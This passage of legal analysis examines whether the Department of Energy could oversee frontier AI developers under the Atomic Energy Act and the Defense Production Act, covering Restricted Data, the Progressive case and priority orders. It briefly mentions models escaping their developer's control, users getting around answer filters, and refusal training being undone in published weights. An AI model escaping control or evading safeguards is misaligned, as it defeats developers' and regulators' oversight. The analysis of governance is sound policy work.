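The department might threaten to withdraw the reactor's authorization unless the developer handed over the results. The reactor's owner could then sue. Courts set aside an agency's decision when it rests on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider, and a customer's AI research has little to do with reactor safety. The threat might still work for a while on a developer in a hurry, particularly if the local grid could not replace the power.

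In *New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969), the First Circuit read the commission's licensing authority narrowly. The state wanted the commission to consider how warm water from a proposed reactor would damage the Connecticut River, but the court held that the commission's authority covered radiation hazards and not heat. Congress later required agencies to study environmental effects through a separate statute. It is hard to see how the 1954 Act could cover software on a customer's computers if it did not cover the heat in a reactor's own cooling water.

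The government's better argument would rest on the words "common defense and security", which seem broad enough to cover a dangerous AI model. But the D.C. Circuit read them more narrowly in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). The court thought Congress was concerned with keeping nuclear material available to the military, preventing its theft or diversion, and denying disloyal people access to it and to classified information. In any case, the NRC, not DOE, administers the licensing section that contains the test.

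### Nuclear materials and AI models

Nuclear licensing works because Congress defined the things that need a license. The definitions in the U.S. Code name plutonium, uranium and thorium, and describe facilities by what they can do with such materials. Officials can add to the list of special nuclear material only after finding that the new material can release substantial quantities of atomic energy, which neither model weights nor computing chips can do.

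The wording that comes closest to covering a data center is in the definition of a utilization facility, which includes equipment "peculiarly adapted for making use of atomic energy" in significant quantities. A data center connected to a reactor does not fit this description, because its chips would run equally well on electricity from gas or wind. If drawing power from a reactor were enough, an aluminium smelter connected to the same reactor would also need a nuclear license.

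In 1954, Congress defined nuclear material and forbade anyone to possess or use it without a license. No federal statute does the same for AI models or computing chips. The Commerce Department requires licenses to export some advanced chips, but under a different law that does not stop an American company from using them in the United States. To copy nuclear licensing, Congress would have to decide which AI systems need a license, and the physical controls that work for uranium would be of limited help. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and a thief has to carry it away, whereas someone who steals model weights can make unlimited copies and leave the original in place.

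## Control of nuclear weapons information in AI models

The Atomic Energy Act controls nuclear information as well as nuclear material. Its criminal penalties for spreading weapons secrets apply to everyone, including software companies that have never handled uranium or held a government contract. These penalties give the Department of Energy its strongest existing authority over private AI developers. With the Justice Department's help, the Department of Energy might stop a company from releasing a model that can explain how to build a nuclear weapon, but it would be relying on a legal theory that no appeals court has approved.

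### Restricted Data and the "born secret" rule

The Act calls the information it protects Restricted Data. Section 2014(y) of title 42 defines this as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that officials have declassified or removed from the category. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page repeats this definition.

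Most government secrets are secret because an official classified them, and officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The definition of Restricted Data has no such limit. It depends on what the data are about, regardless of who produced them or whether any official has seen them. Lawyers therefore call Restricted Data "born secret", a phrase that does not appear in the Act. Congress adopted this approach in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. A history of nuclear secrecy on the Federation of American Scientists website describes the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor as the only American statutes to set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

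The rule has affected private work. *AI "Born Secret"?*, a Princeton University essay by Zhang and Henderson, describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using public sources. According to the essay, the government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute. In 2001 the department applied the rule to a laser method of enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex Systems had developed.

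A model can explain a great deal of nuclear physics without producing Restricted Data, because officials long ago declassified most of the physics in a reactor textbook. Section 2162 of the U.S. Code requires the Department of Energy to keep reviewing the category and to declassify whatever it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". If the data relate mainly to the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the President settles any dispute.

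Publishing classified information does not declassify it. If a hobbyist correctly guesses a detail of a weapon design and posts it online, the Department of Energy still considers the detail Restricted Data, and cleared officials will generally decline to say whether the guess was right. A developer that trains a model on the public internet may therefore have Restricted Data in its training set and no easy way to find out.

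### Classification decisions, permits and clearances

Suppose a developer's staff notice that their model, trained entirely on public sources, can supply details of a weapon design that those sources leave out. The department's classification officers could examine the answers and decide that some are Restricted Data. Their decision would not by itself require the company to do anything, but it would be important evidence in a later court case.

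The department's security rules would not apply either. Section 2201(i) of the U.S. Code allows the department to make rules to protect Restricted Data that a person receives "in connection with any activity authorized pursuant to this chapter". A company usually becomes subject to these rules through a contract, a license or an access permit. Access permits, issued under part 725 of the department's regulations, let private firms see secret technical data for their own work, such as uranium enrichment. In return, the firm accepts security rules and its employees need clearances. Officials grant these only after finding that access will not endanger the common defense and security.

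The developer in the example received no secrets through any of these channels, so the department could not order it to vet its engineers or guard its servers, even if the model had worked out a closely held secret. A laboratory contractor with a paper copy of the same information would have to lock it in a safe.

A private AI developer that signs an agreement with the Department of Energy could become subject to the department's fines for mishandling classified information. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2282b, these fines apply to anyone with a "contract or agreement" with the department and can reach $100,000 per violation, before inflation increases. A developer might sign such an agreement to let the department's laboratories test its model for nuclear knowledge, and would then have to protect any classified results it received.

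### Criminal penalties

Under Section 2274 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, anyone who has Restricted Data, lawfully or not, and communicates, transmits or discloses it to another person with intent to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation can go to prison for life. If the person lacked that intent but had "reason to believe" the data would be used for either purpose, the maximum is ten years and a $50,000 fine. Section 2275 punishes acquiring Restricted Data, but only with intent to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation.

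A frontier AI developer is very unlikely to want to injure the United States, so the government would have to rely on the phrase "reason to believe" in section 2274. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court held that similar words in the Espionage Act required the government to show bad faith. A developer could also point out that section 2274 refers to data that "will be utilized" to cause harm, whereas most people who ask a chatbot about nuclear weapons are curious or writing a novel.

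A less familiar offence, under 42 U.S.C. § 2277, would be easier to prove because the government does not have to show that anyone would be harmed. The section applies to current and former employees and contractors of any federal agency, not only the Energy Department, and to the contractors' employees. It forbids them to knowingly communicate Restricted Data to an unauthorized person if they know or have reason to believe both that the data are restricted and that the person is unauthorized.

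Several frontier AI developers sell their models to federal agencies, so they are contractors within the ordinary meaning of the section. Its text does not require the secret to have come from the government contract. A court might read in that requirement, because the section seems meant for people whom the government has trusted with secrets, and it would be odd for an unrelated sale, such as office software for the Agriculture Department, to change what a company may say about physics. The maximum fine of $12,500 would not deter a large developer, but the government can also seek an injunction against a violation of any provision of the Act.

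### *United States v. Progressive*

Under Section 2280 of the U.S. Code, if the department judges that someone has violated the Act or is about to, the Attorney General may ask a court for an injunction. The department must then prove its case to the judge. The government's best-known use of this power was against a magazine, and that case is the closest precedent for trying to stop the release of an AI model.

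*The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to investigate the secrecy around nuclear weapons. Morland had no access to classified documents and used published material and interviews to write an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. On February 27, 1979, the managing editor sent the article to the department and asked it to check the technical accuracy.

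The department's reviewers concluded that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. Its general counsel called the magazine on March 1 to ask it not to publish, and another official offered on March 2 to help rewrite the secret passages. The magazine refused. The government sued on March 8 and obtained a temporary order the next day, ten days after the article reached the department.

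In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. He held that publishing in a magazine counted as communicating under section 2274. He also found that the article contained nonpublic concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb, even though Morland had used public sources. Warren thought that combining scattered facts took skill and that the result could be more dangerous than any of the facts alone. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a bomb would need a large industrial base and a team of scientists, but thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a weapon sooner.

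Courts strongly disfavour prior restraints, orders that stop speech before it happens. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the papers were historical, the government had not shown that they endangered national security, and no specific statute forbade their publication. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom but a later court could correct the mistake, whereas wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war.

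The magazine asked Judge Warren to reconsider after a researcher found two weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government admitted that one of them revealed all three concepts it was trying to protect, but said that officials had declassified the reports by mistake. Warren kept the injunction in force in June, ruling that a mistaken declassification did not put the secret in the public domain and that newspaper and magazine articles on the subject were too speculative to matter.

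The magazine appealed. On September 16, while the appeal was pending, a Madison newspaper published a letter describing a similar design by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government dropped the case as moot, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The Justice Department announced in 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone.

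The decision is weak authority because one district judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and a judge considering a preliminary injunction decides only who is likely to win. No higher court ruled on whether Congress may make private ideas secret from the moment they are created. Warren also did not decide what should happen when every important fact is already public and easy to find, because he concluded that Morland had revealed something new.

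The case also exposed a practical problem with using the courts. A group of scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that by suing, the government had confirmed that Morland's design was substantially right, which outsiders could not have known. Similarly, if a model gave ten different answers to a weapons question and the department went to court over one of them, it would reveal which was correct. A judge can hear evidence in private, as Warren did, but the defendants in that case refused the clearances they needed to attend, and only their lawyers saw the secret evidence. An AI company might have to decide whether to let its engineers accept clearances, which carry lifelong duties of secrecy, before they could learn what their model had got right.

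### Whether model weights are Restricted Data

Section 2274 covers "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data", which seems broad enough to include a file of model weights if the file contains such data in some form. A compressed copy of a classified report is still classified, even though reading it requires the right software. The same might be true of weights that let anyone extract a classified design.

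The comparison is fair when a model has memorized a passage of text, but much less fair when it works out the answer from general physics and engineering. A good physicist might reach the same answer, and nobody would call a physicist's education Restricted Data. The model in the example probably does both, and its developer may be unable to identify which weights produced the answer.

Zhang and Henderson think that what counts as born secret may depend on how the developer releases the model. If a company publishes the weights and the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, the weights, or at least the relevant part of them, may be born secret. If the company keeps the weights and can block dangerous answers, perhaps only the answers are born secret. This distinction is sensible in practice, but it fits awkwardly with the definition of Restricted Data, which depends on what the data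 concern and not on who can reach them. A classified report, for example, remains classified even if someone leaves it in a public place. A filter seems more relevant to the separate question of whether the company has communicated anything.

Calling the weights Restricted Data would have little effect on a developer that kept them to itself and had no federal contracts. The Act does not make it a crime merely to possess Restricted Data, and the department's storage rules would not apply. The effect on a federal contractor could be much larger, because a contractor that knew the weights were restricted might violate section 2277 by copying them to a cloud provider's servers or giving access to an engineer without a clearance. A literal reading of the section would make it very hard to run the model as a business, which is a reason for a court to hesitate before adopting it.

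### Who communicates when a user prompts a model

If a user asks a model about weapon design and receives an answer containing Restricted Data, the model cannot be guilty of a crime because it is not a legal person. The user has received the information but has not necessarily passed it to anyone, and commits an offence under section 2275 only by seeking it with the harmful intent that section requires. The other party that might be liable is the developer, which built the model, runs it on its servers and sends the answer.

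Zhang and Henderson argue that the developer may well have communicated Restricted Data, and that there is a "high chance" of liability even if the model drew on public sources. In their reading, Warren treated the magazine's "reason to believe" as settled once the government showed that the information could do harm. They also argue that developers have weakened their own position by warning publicly about nuclear risks. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that models were getting substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons.

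There are good reasons to doubt that a court would go this far. The editors of *The Progressive* knew what the article contained, and senior officials had told them that publishing it would injure the country. A developer whose model answers millions of questions a day does not know what most of the answers contain. A general warning that future models may be dangerous also does not tell the developer that a particular answer reveals a secret. A company that spent heavily on filters and missed one cleverly disguised request would have a strong defence.

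That defence would become much weaker if the department wrote to warn the company that its model was answering a specific type of question with Restricted Data, because the company could no longer claim ignorance. The letter would not be a binding order, but the company would risk prosecution if it continued to give the answers, and its lawyers would probably tell it to block them that day. Officials would need to write carefully, since the letter itself could reveal a secret.

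The analysis is different if the developer publishes the weights. Users can then run the model on their own computers, so the developer sends no answers and may never learn that anyone asked. Because the developer has communicated only the weights, its liability would depend almost entirely on whether they incorporate Restricted Data, the point on which the law is least clear.

### Whether the department could stop a release

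The government's case would be strongest if the model, like Morland's article, combined public facts into weapon design information that was not public before. Suppose laboratory scientists test the model and find that it reliably explains a step that no published source gets right. The Secretary tells the company about this finding and asks it to delay the release. If the company refuses, the Attorney General asks a court for an injunction under section 2280.

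A court could probably find a narrow remedy for a model that users reach through the company's own service. Warren's injunction covered only the secret parts of Morland's article, and the government had offered to help rewrite them. A judge could similarly order the company to block certain answers but otherwise let it release the model. Deciding how reliable the filters must be would be harder, because users regularly find ways around them.

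There is no obvious way to remove secret information from published weights. Developers can train a model to refuse certain questions or try to remove knowledge from it, but outsiders with the weights can often undo these measures. An injunction against publishing the weights might therefore suppress the whole model, including its ability to write software or translate text, because of a few answers about physics. Courts want a prior restraint to be as narrow as possible. But the government could argue that it would have no second chance, since nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. Zhang and Henderson consider open release the more urgent danger for this reason.

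Much may depend on whether a court regards model weights as speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) say the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Yet they also treat limits on open release, or on access through a company's interface, as a prior restraint. They cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for a future law on classifying AI research, a more cautious use of the Act than Zhang and Henderson's.

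The government would have a weak case if the model only repeated what anyone could find in a library. Hydrogen bomb concepts that were secret in March 1979 have been in print since that autumn, and a judge would ask how another copy could cause immediate and irreparable harm. The department could answer that the information is technically still restricted. That argument might satisfy the legal definition, but it would persuade few judges to suppress a product used by millions of people.

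The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) placed the Atomic Energy Act among the "somewhat less promising" existing laws for overseeing AI, behind several others, including export controls. That ranking is reasonable for AI oversight in general, but the Act is one of the few federal laws that allow the government to seek a court order against a purely domestic release. According to lawyers at Paul, Weiss, the government used Commerce Department export control directives to restrict Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, after their release. The lawyers warned that acting after release will not always work, particularly for open models.

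### Unclassified nuclear information

The department also has power over some sensitive unclassified information. 42 U.S.C. § 2168 requires the Secretary to prohibit the unauthorized spread of certain unclassified information about nuclear facilities, the security measures that protect them, and weapon designs that were once Restricted Data. The Secretary can fine violators, including those who are not contractors, up to $100,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation.

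Section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Secretary of Energy restrict the release of some unclassified information about atomic energy defense programmes. This power may be useful against a model that has learned too much from declassified reports, but it covers only information whose release would significantly increase the likelihood of illegal weapons production, or of theft or sabotage of nuclear materials or facilities. The Secretary must impose only the minimum restrictions needed, and a court can review the Secretary's decisions.

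The department has narrowed the power further. *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*, the Department of Energy regulation that carries out section 2168, describes its subject as "certain unclassified Government information", and the department has explained that the category includes only government information. A developer might face a fine if its model memorized a leaked security plan for a weapons plant and recited it to users, but the rule would not cover an answer the model assembled from physics journals. Because the statute does not contain the word "Government", the Secretary could try to widen the regulation after public comment, but claiming a power to suppress unclassified private speech would invite an immediate challenge.

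### Help for foreign nuclear programmes

Part 810 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations applies to Americans who help other countries with nuclear technology. It is based on section 2077 of the Atomic Energy Act as codified, which forbids anyone to take part, "directly or indirectly", in producing special nuclear material abroad without authorization. The regulation covers reactors as well as enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that can yield bomb material. It gives a general authorization for many kinds of civilian help to friendly countries. Other work needs specific approval, and under section 2201 the Secretary must personally decide on transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

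A company can violate Part 810 by sending either technical data or equipment, and sharing controlled data with a foreign employee in the United States can count as an export. Congress amended the penalty section of the U.S. Code in 2018 so that civil fines apply to a violation of any provision of section 2077. Wilful violations are crimes, and the government can also seek an injunction.

The rule could clearly apply to some AI work. For example, a reactor company might give a developer its unpublished fuel designs to train a specialized model. If the developer then offered that model to customers in China, it would be transferring controlled technology and would need approval, just as it would to send the designs themselves.

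A general-purpose model trained on public sources is a harder case, because Part 810 exempts publicly available information and technology. If a user in Tehran asks how a gas centrifuge works and the model gives a textbook answer, the developer has probably exported nothing that needs authorization. If the model solves an engineering problem that has no published solution, the exemption no longer clearly applies. The developer could still argue that it sold a general tool and did not take part in anyone's enrichment programme. That argument is convincing when an anonymous user asks a single question, but much less so when the company's AI agents spend a week designing rotor parts for a customer that it knows to be a foreign nuclear agency, since an engineering firm would need authorization for the same work.

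Other export rules raise the same difficulty. An article in Just Security argues that current models can probably generate technical information controlled under the rules on arms and dual-use goods, and that a foreign adversary may need only ordinary access to a model, not its weights. It also argues that these rules fit such models poorly because they were designed for discrete transfers. A licensing officer can review a specific drawing before it goes to a specific buyer, but cannot review a chatbot's answer in advance because the answer does not exist until the customer asks for it.

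Part 810 authorizations cover only unclassified information, so they cannot make it lawful to export weapon designs. A model's answer containing Restricted Data would remain subject to the criminal provisions whatever approval the developer had obtained.

### No duty to test or report in advance

The department learned about Morland's article because the magazine sent it a copy. The Act did not require the magazine to do so, nor does it require a developer to test a model for nuclear knowledge, report the results or wait for an official opinion before release. A developer that never tests may be in a better legal position than one that does, because it has less reason to believe that its model reveals secrets. This perverse incentive is a good argument for the clear thresholds and evaluation guidance that Zhang and Henderson want from the government.

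The Act contains one duty to volunteer information. Under section 2181(c) of the U.S. Code, anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy must report it within 180 days, unless a patent application describes it. If a developer's research model found a cheaper way to enrich uranium, the company might have to file a report. If a customer's prompts led to the discovery, the duty might fall on the customer. The section does not address discoveries that no human made. In either case, the report would describe the invention, possibly months after the model went on sale, and would not have to cover the model's other capabilities.

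If the department already suspects a problem, it can use its subpoena power under the Atomic Energy Act to demand the results of the company's nuclear-related model tests and call its engineers to testify about them. Like a subpoena under the Organization Act, such a subpoena would not clearly require the company to run a new test or give officials access to an unreleased model. The Atomic Energy Act's inspection power applies to licensees and to certain research that the department supports, not to every company that might hold a secret.

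States might not be able to fill this gap. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for mass-casualty harms from nuclear and other weapons. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may already reserve control of nuclear information to the federal government, in which case a similar state law would be partly invalid.

All of these powers depend on a connection to nuclear weapons, nuclear material or atomic energy. A model that can design a pathogen, break into a power company's network or escape its developer's control produces no Restricted Data by doing so, and the department could not use the Act to keep it off the market. The Federation of American Scientists anticipated part of this problem in its *Progressive* brief, when it told Warren that recombinant DNA, then a new technology, might reveal means of destruction that nobody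 should publish. Congress has never passed a law making biological research secret from the moment someone produces it.

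## Priority orders and allocation under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the President could put military production ahead of civilian business. Title I lets officials give private companies orders about "materials, services, and facilities" of almost any kind, not just nuclear ones. The President has delegated part of this power to the Secretary of Energy, who used it in March 2026 to make an oil company reopen a pipeline. However, the Commerce Department holds most of the power to give such orders to an AI developer, and the Act works much better for making a company supply something than for making it withhold something.

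### What the President can require

Section 101(a) of the Defense Production Act, codified at 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a) (*Priority in contracts and orders*), gives the President two powers. Under the first, he can require a company to perform a contract or order ahead of its other business if he considers that contract or order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The same power lets him make the company accept the order if he finds the company capable of doing the work. Employment contracts are exempt, so the government could not use the section to force a developer's engineers to work for it.

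The second power, allocation, lets the President direct how companies distribute or use materials, services and facilities, on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. During a chip shortage, for example, he might reserve part of a factory's output for military suppliers.

Under section 101(b), before the government controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting the market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition of using Title I at all, but the statute requires them only for control of general distribution. The government could therefore place a single priority-rated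 order for computing time without finding that computing was scarce.

Congress added section 101(c) in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo. It lets the President order priority performance or allocation of materials, equipment and services "to maximize domestic energy supplies". Before every such order, he must find that the items are scarce, and that they are critical and essential to producing, transporting or conserving energy or to building and maintaining energy facilities. He must also find that the energy work could not reasonably go ahead without the order. The most important feature of the subsection for an AI developer is that the items need not be energy themselves. A drilling rig or an engineering firm's services would qualify.

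Section 102 (*Hoarding of designated scarce materials* in the U.S. Code) also lets the President designate scarce materials that nobody may stockpile beyond reasonable business needs. He could designate advanced chips, but a developer filling a new data center could easily show that it needed them. Section 103 makes it a crime to willfully violate any of these provisions or an order under them, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A large developer could easily pay the fine, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

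### How the power reaches the Energy Secretary

The Act gives all of these powers to the President. *Executive Order 13603*, which President Obama signed in 2012, divides the section 101 powers among departments by sector. Agriculture has food, Health and Human Services has health resources, Transportation has civil transport, Defense has water, and Energy has "all forms of energy". The order defines energy to include electricity, fuels and atomic energy, along with their production, conservation, use, control and distribution. Commerce has everything else, including chips, cloud computing and AI models, since no other department's sector mentions them.

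An order also requires a written determination, under section 202 of the 2012 executive order, that the programme it would support is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes this determination for military programmes, the Secretary of Energy for energy programmes and "directly related activities", and the Secretary of Homeland Security for the rest. One department may therefore decide that a programme qualifies for support while another controls the resources it needs.

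Section 203 of the order separately gave the energy power in section 101(c) to Commerce, except that the Energy Secretary decided what was critical and essential. Before 2026, the Energy Department could find that a power plant badly needed a turbine, but only Commerce could use section 101(c) to move the plant up the manufacturer's queue.

President Trump changed this arrangement twice in 2026. Executive Order 14391, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (Federal Register, 2026), let the Energy Secretary use section 101(c) independently of Commerce from March 13. A second order with the same title (White House, 2026) followed on September 8 and added the Secretary of the Interior.

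| Provision of the 2012 order | Original text | After March 13, 2026 | After September 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201(a)(2): priorities and allocation for energy | Energy, for "all forms of energy" | Unchanged | Interior and Energy, each independently, for all forms of energy "under their purview" |
| 202(b): deciding which energy programmes qualify | Energy | Unchanged | Interior and Energy, each independently |
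| 203: the energy power in section 101(c) | Commerce, with Energy finding what is critical and essential | Commerce and Energy, each independently, with Energy still making that finding | Interior, Commerce and Energy, each independently, with no finding reserved to Energy |

Since September, the Energy Secretary still has the power over energy but now shares it with the Interior Secretary. The Energy Secretary could have lost power only through the phrase "under their purview", which the order does not define. The phrase probably leaves electricity and nuclear power with Energy and gives Interior the oil, gas and coal on federal land. If the two secretaries disagree, the dispute goes first to the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body, and also to the National Security Council if it involves military operations or defense infrastructure. Neither order mentions AI or computing,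 or changes Commerce's power over everything else.

The March and September orders amend only the provisions on priorities and allocation. Financial incentives for industry come under Title III of the Act, and the 2012 order had already delegated that authority to the Energy and Interior departments. Some press accounts have made the newer orders sound broader or different. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the March order let Energy Secretary Chris Wright offer such incentives, and that the September order gave similar authority to Interior Secretary Doug Burgum.

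The President could quickly reassign the Act's powers among officials again. In March 2020 he issued three orders within ten days delegating its powers over medical supplies, the first two to the health secretary and the third adding the Secretary of Homeland Security. He could just as easily give the Energy Secretary authority over "AI models and computing services." That would change which official signs an order to a developer, but section 101 would still have to allow the order.

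### The department's rules for rated orders

Under section 101(d), each department with delegated power must issue rules for using it. The Energy Department's rules for section 101(a) are in the *Energy Priorities and Allocations System*, part 217 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A rated order must have a delivery date, an authorized signature, a statement that it is for national defense, and a rating of DO or DX. Orders rated DO take priority over unrated orders, and orders rated DX take priority over both.

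The company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing and 10 for a DX order. In an emergency it may have only two days. It cannot charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, and it must put the same rating on its own orders to suppliers. The rules protect it from damages if filling the order makes it break commitments to other customers. For example, a cloud company that delayed an AI developer's booking by three months to fill a rated order would not owe the developer damages for the delay.

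A company may refuse a rated order on several grounds, and three of them could matter to a developer:

- The buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The company does not supply the item or cannot perform the service.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

The third ground would seem to cover a model that a developer has trained and runs only for its own staff. But the grounds apply only "unless otherwise directed" by the department, and a developer that already sells similar services may have to accept orders up to the amount it has sold.

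Under the rules, the department may use allocation only if rated orders would not produce enough of what is needed for national defense, or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. Officials must first write a plan that names the shortage, the suppliers, the duration and the likely effect on civilians. They must also share the burden fairly among suppliers. The Secretary signs each order, and the President must approve the findings if the department wants to control general distribution.

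The department's rules for section 101(c) are in part 216, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Materials Allocation and Priority Performance Under Contracts or Orders* (1978). They are written for energy companies that ask the government for help. The applicant describes its project, estimates how much energy is at stake, and shows that it tried and failed to get its supplies through normal business channels. Having to pay more is not a sufficient reason for help. In July 2026, four months after the President let the department act alone, part 216 still required officials to send their findings to Commerce for the remaining decisions. A company that received a section 101(c) order could argue that the department had not followed its own rules.

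### What the department has done with the Act

Wright used the new power the day he received it. He directed Sable Offshore, a Texas company, to restore an oil field and pipeline system off southern California, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that a 2015 spill had damaged the system. The Department of Energy's order (2026) named Sable and an affiliate, Pacific Pipeline Company. It cited section 101(c) and relied on the national energy emergency the President had declared in January 2025. Oil began moving the next day, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Trump orders restart of California offshore oil transport* (2026).

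The Sable order goes well beyond giving one customer's order priority, since the department told a company to operate an entire facility. It also shows how quickly the Secretary can act. It is poor evidence of what happens when a company refuses, because Sable had been trying to restart the system over California's opposition, and the order gave it federal authority to cite against state regulators. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Pipeline Order to Test Limits of Cold War-Era Authority* (2026) expected litigation over whether a declared energy crisis lets the federal government override a state's power to regulate companies within its borders. An unwilling frontier AI developer would raise different objections, beginning with whether its business has anything to do with energy supply.

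Most of the department's activity under the Act in 2026 has involved spending. Title III lets the government use loans, grants, purchases and purchase commitments to expand production. In April the President signed several findings that energy projects qualified for this support. One of them, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), covers "large-scale energy and energy-related infrastructure", waives several of the statute's usual conditions and directs the Energy Secretary to carry it out.

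The money comes from $1 billion that Congress set aside in 2025. Roll Call listed up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland, up to $50 million for transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. If a developer took a grant for a power plant beside its data center, the department could attach conditions, but the developer could avoid them by declining the grant.

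### Computing, models and tests as energy resources

Computing is not a form of energy in any ordinary sense, and the 2012 order is more naturally read as letting the Energy Secretary direct how people use electricity, but not what they make with it. Because the order defines energy to include its "use", it could be argued that a data center is an energy resource, since it uses a great deal of energy. But that reading would also cover steel mills and laundries, and would leave Commerce with little of its authority over everything other than energy.

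Section 101(c) gives the department a stronger basis for an order, because it covers services that an energy project needs. For example, a group of utilities might be designing new transmission lines with a developer's AI agents when the developer runs short of computing capacity and starts rationing its customers. The department could designate the lines as an eligible energy project, find that the AI service is scarce and essential to building them, and order the developer to serve the utilities first. The text seems to allow this. But a rival developer could often do the same work, and the department would then struggle to show that the service was scarce or that the project depended on the order.

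The developer would have to sell the utilities the same service it sells to other customers, but it would not have to hand over the model's weights, which most frontier developers do not sell. The order would not address the model's safety.

A priority order for a safety test is harder to justify, because the department would first need an energy programme that the test supports. A study of whether AI models can break into the software that controls the power grid might count as directly related to distributing electricity, and the definition of national defense in the 2012 order includes protecting critical infrastructure. The department would then need Commerce's permission to rate an order for an AI service, unless it could make the findings for section 101(c). With either the permission or the findings, it could buy priority access to a model already on the market, and the national laboratories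 could run the tests. The rating would be useful only if the developer was short of capacity or unwilling to sell.

The weapons laboratories have a separate route to priority orders. The 2012 executive order requires Commerce to let other agencies rate orders for approved programmes, and Commerce has long allowed this for the Department of Energy's atomic energy work. NNSA could therefore obtain chips, or a commercial model, ahead of private customers if its weapons programme needed them. It might also describe tests of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge as part of an approved programme.

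The department or NNSA would find it harder to obtain an unreleased model, because the developer could cite the exception for items it makes for its own use. If ordered to run new tests on its own model, the developer could object that it does not supply that service. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, or tends to escape human control, have no real connection to energy. The Secretary of Homeland Security might approve a programme for those tests, and Commerce would control the orders. The Act also gives the government a separate power to demand information, which does not require a purchase.

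An AI company is more likely to encounter the department's power when buying electrical equipment. Lawyers at Covington thought the March order could have important consequences for the supply chains that bring energy to AI data centers. If the department gives a priority rating to a utility's order for transformers, a developer waiting for the same model may wait longer, but the developer benefits if the rated order is for a power plant that will supply it.

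### Orders to hold a model back

A priority order requires a company to deliver something but does not stop it from selling the same thing to others, and a software developer can usually supply every buyer. A developer that gives a laboratory early access to its model under a rated order can still release the model to the public the next day. The government might try to delay a training run by ordering so much computing that the developer had none left, but part 217 forbids buyers to order more than they need.

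Under part 217, the department can issue an allocation directive that requires a company to "stop or reduce production of an item" or forbids it to use particular materials, services or facilities. There is a wartime precedent from 1942, when the War Production Board, acting under an earlier statute, ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that miners and machinery could go to copper and other metals the military needed. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Company* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government did not owe the mine owners compensation.

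Closing a gold mine freed scarce resources, but withholding a finished AI model would free almost none, because giving a copy to one user does not leave less for another. To block a model's release under the Act, the government would have to treat "allocate" as a general word for "control" and use a law about shortages to deal with a product it thought too dangerous. Stopping a training run would be more drastic but easier to justify under the Act, because it would free thousands of chips and a large amount of electricity for other uses.

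Electricity is also the one input over which the Energy Secretary plainly has delegated authority. During a war, with defense factories short of electricity, the Secretary might limit how much data centers could use for training. But section 106 of the Act, which designates energy as a strategic and critical material, adds that this designation creates no new authority to allocate electricity, so the department would have to rely on section 101 alone. It would also have to show a real shortage, explain why rated orders would not solve it, and treat suppliers equitably. A directive that cut electricity to one developer a week after it reported alarming test results, while its competitors kept training, would look like a safety order rather than a response to a shortage.

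### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

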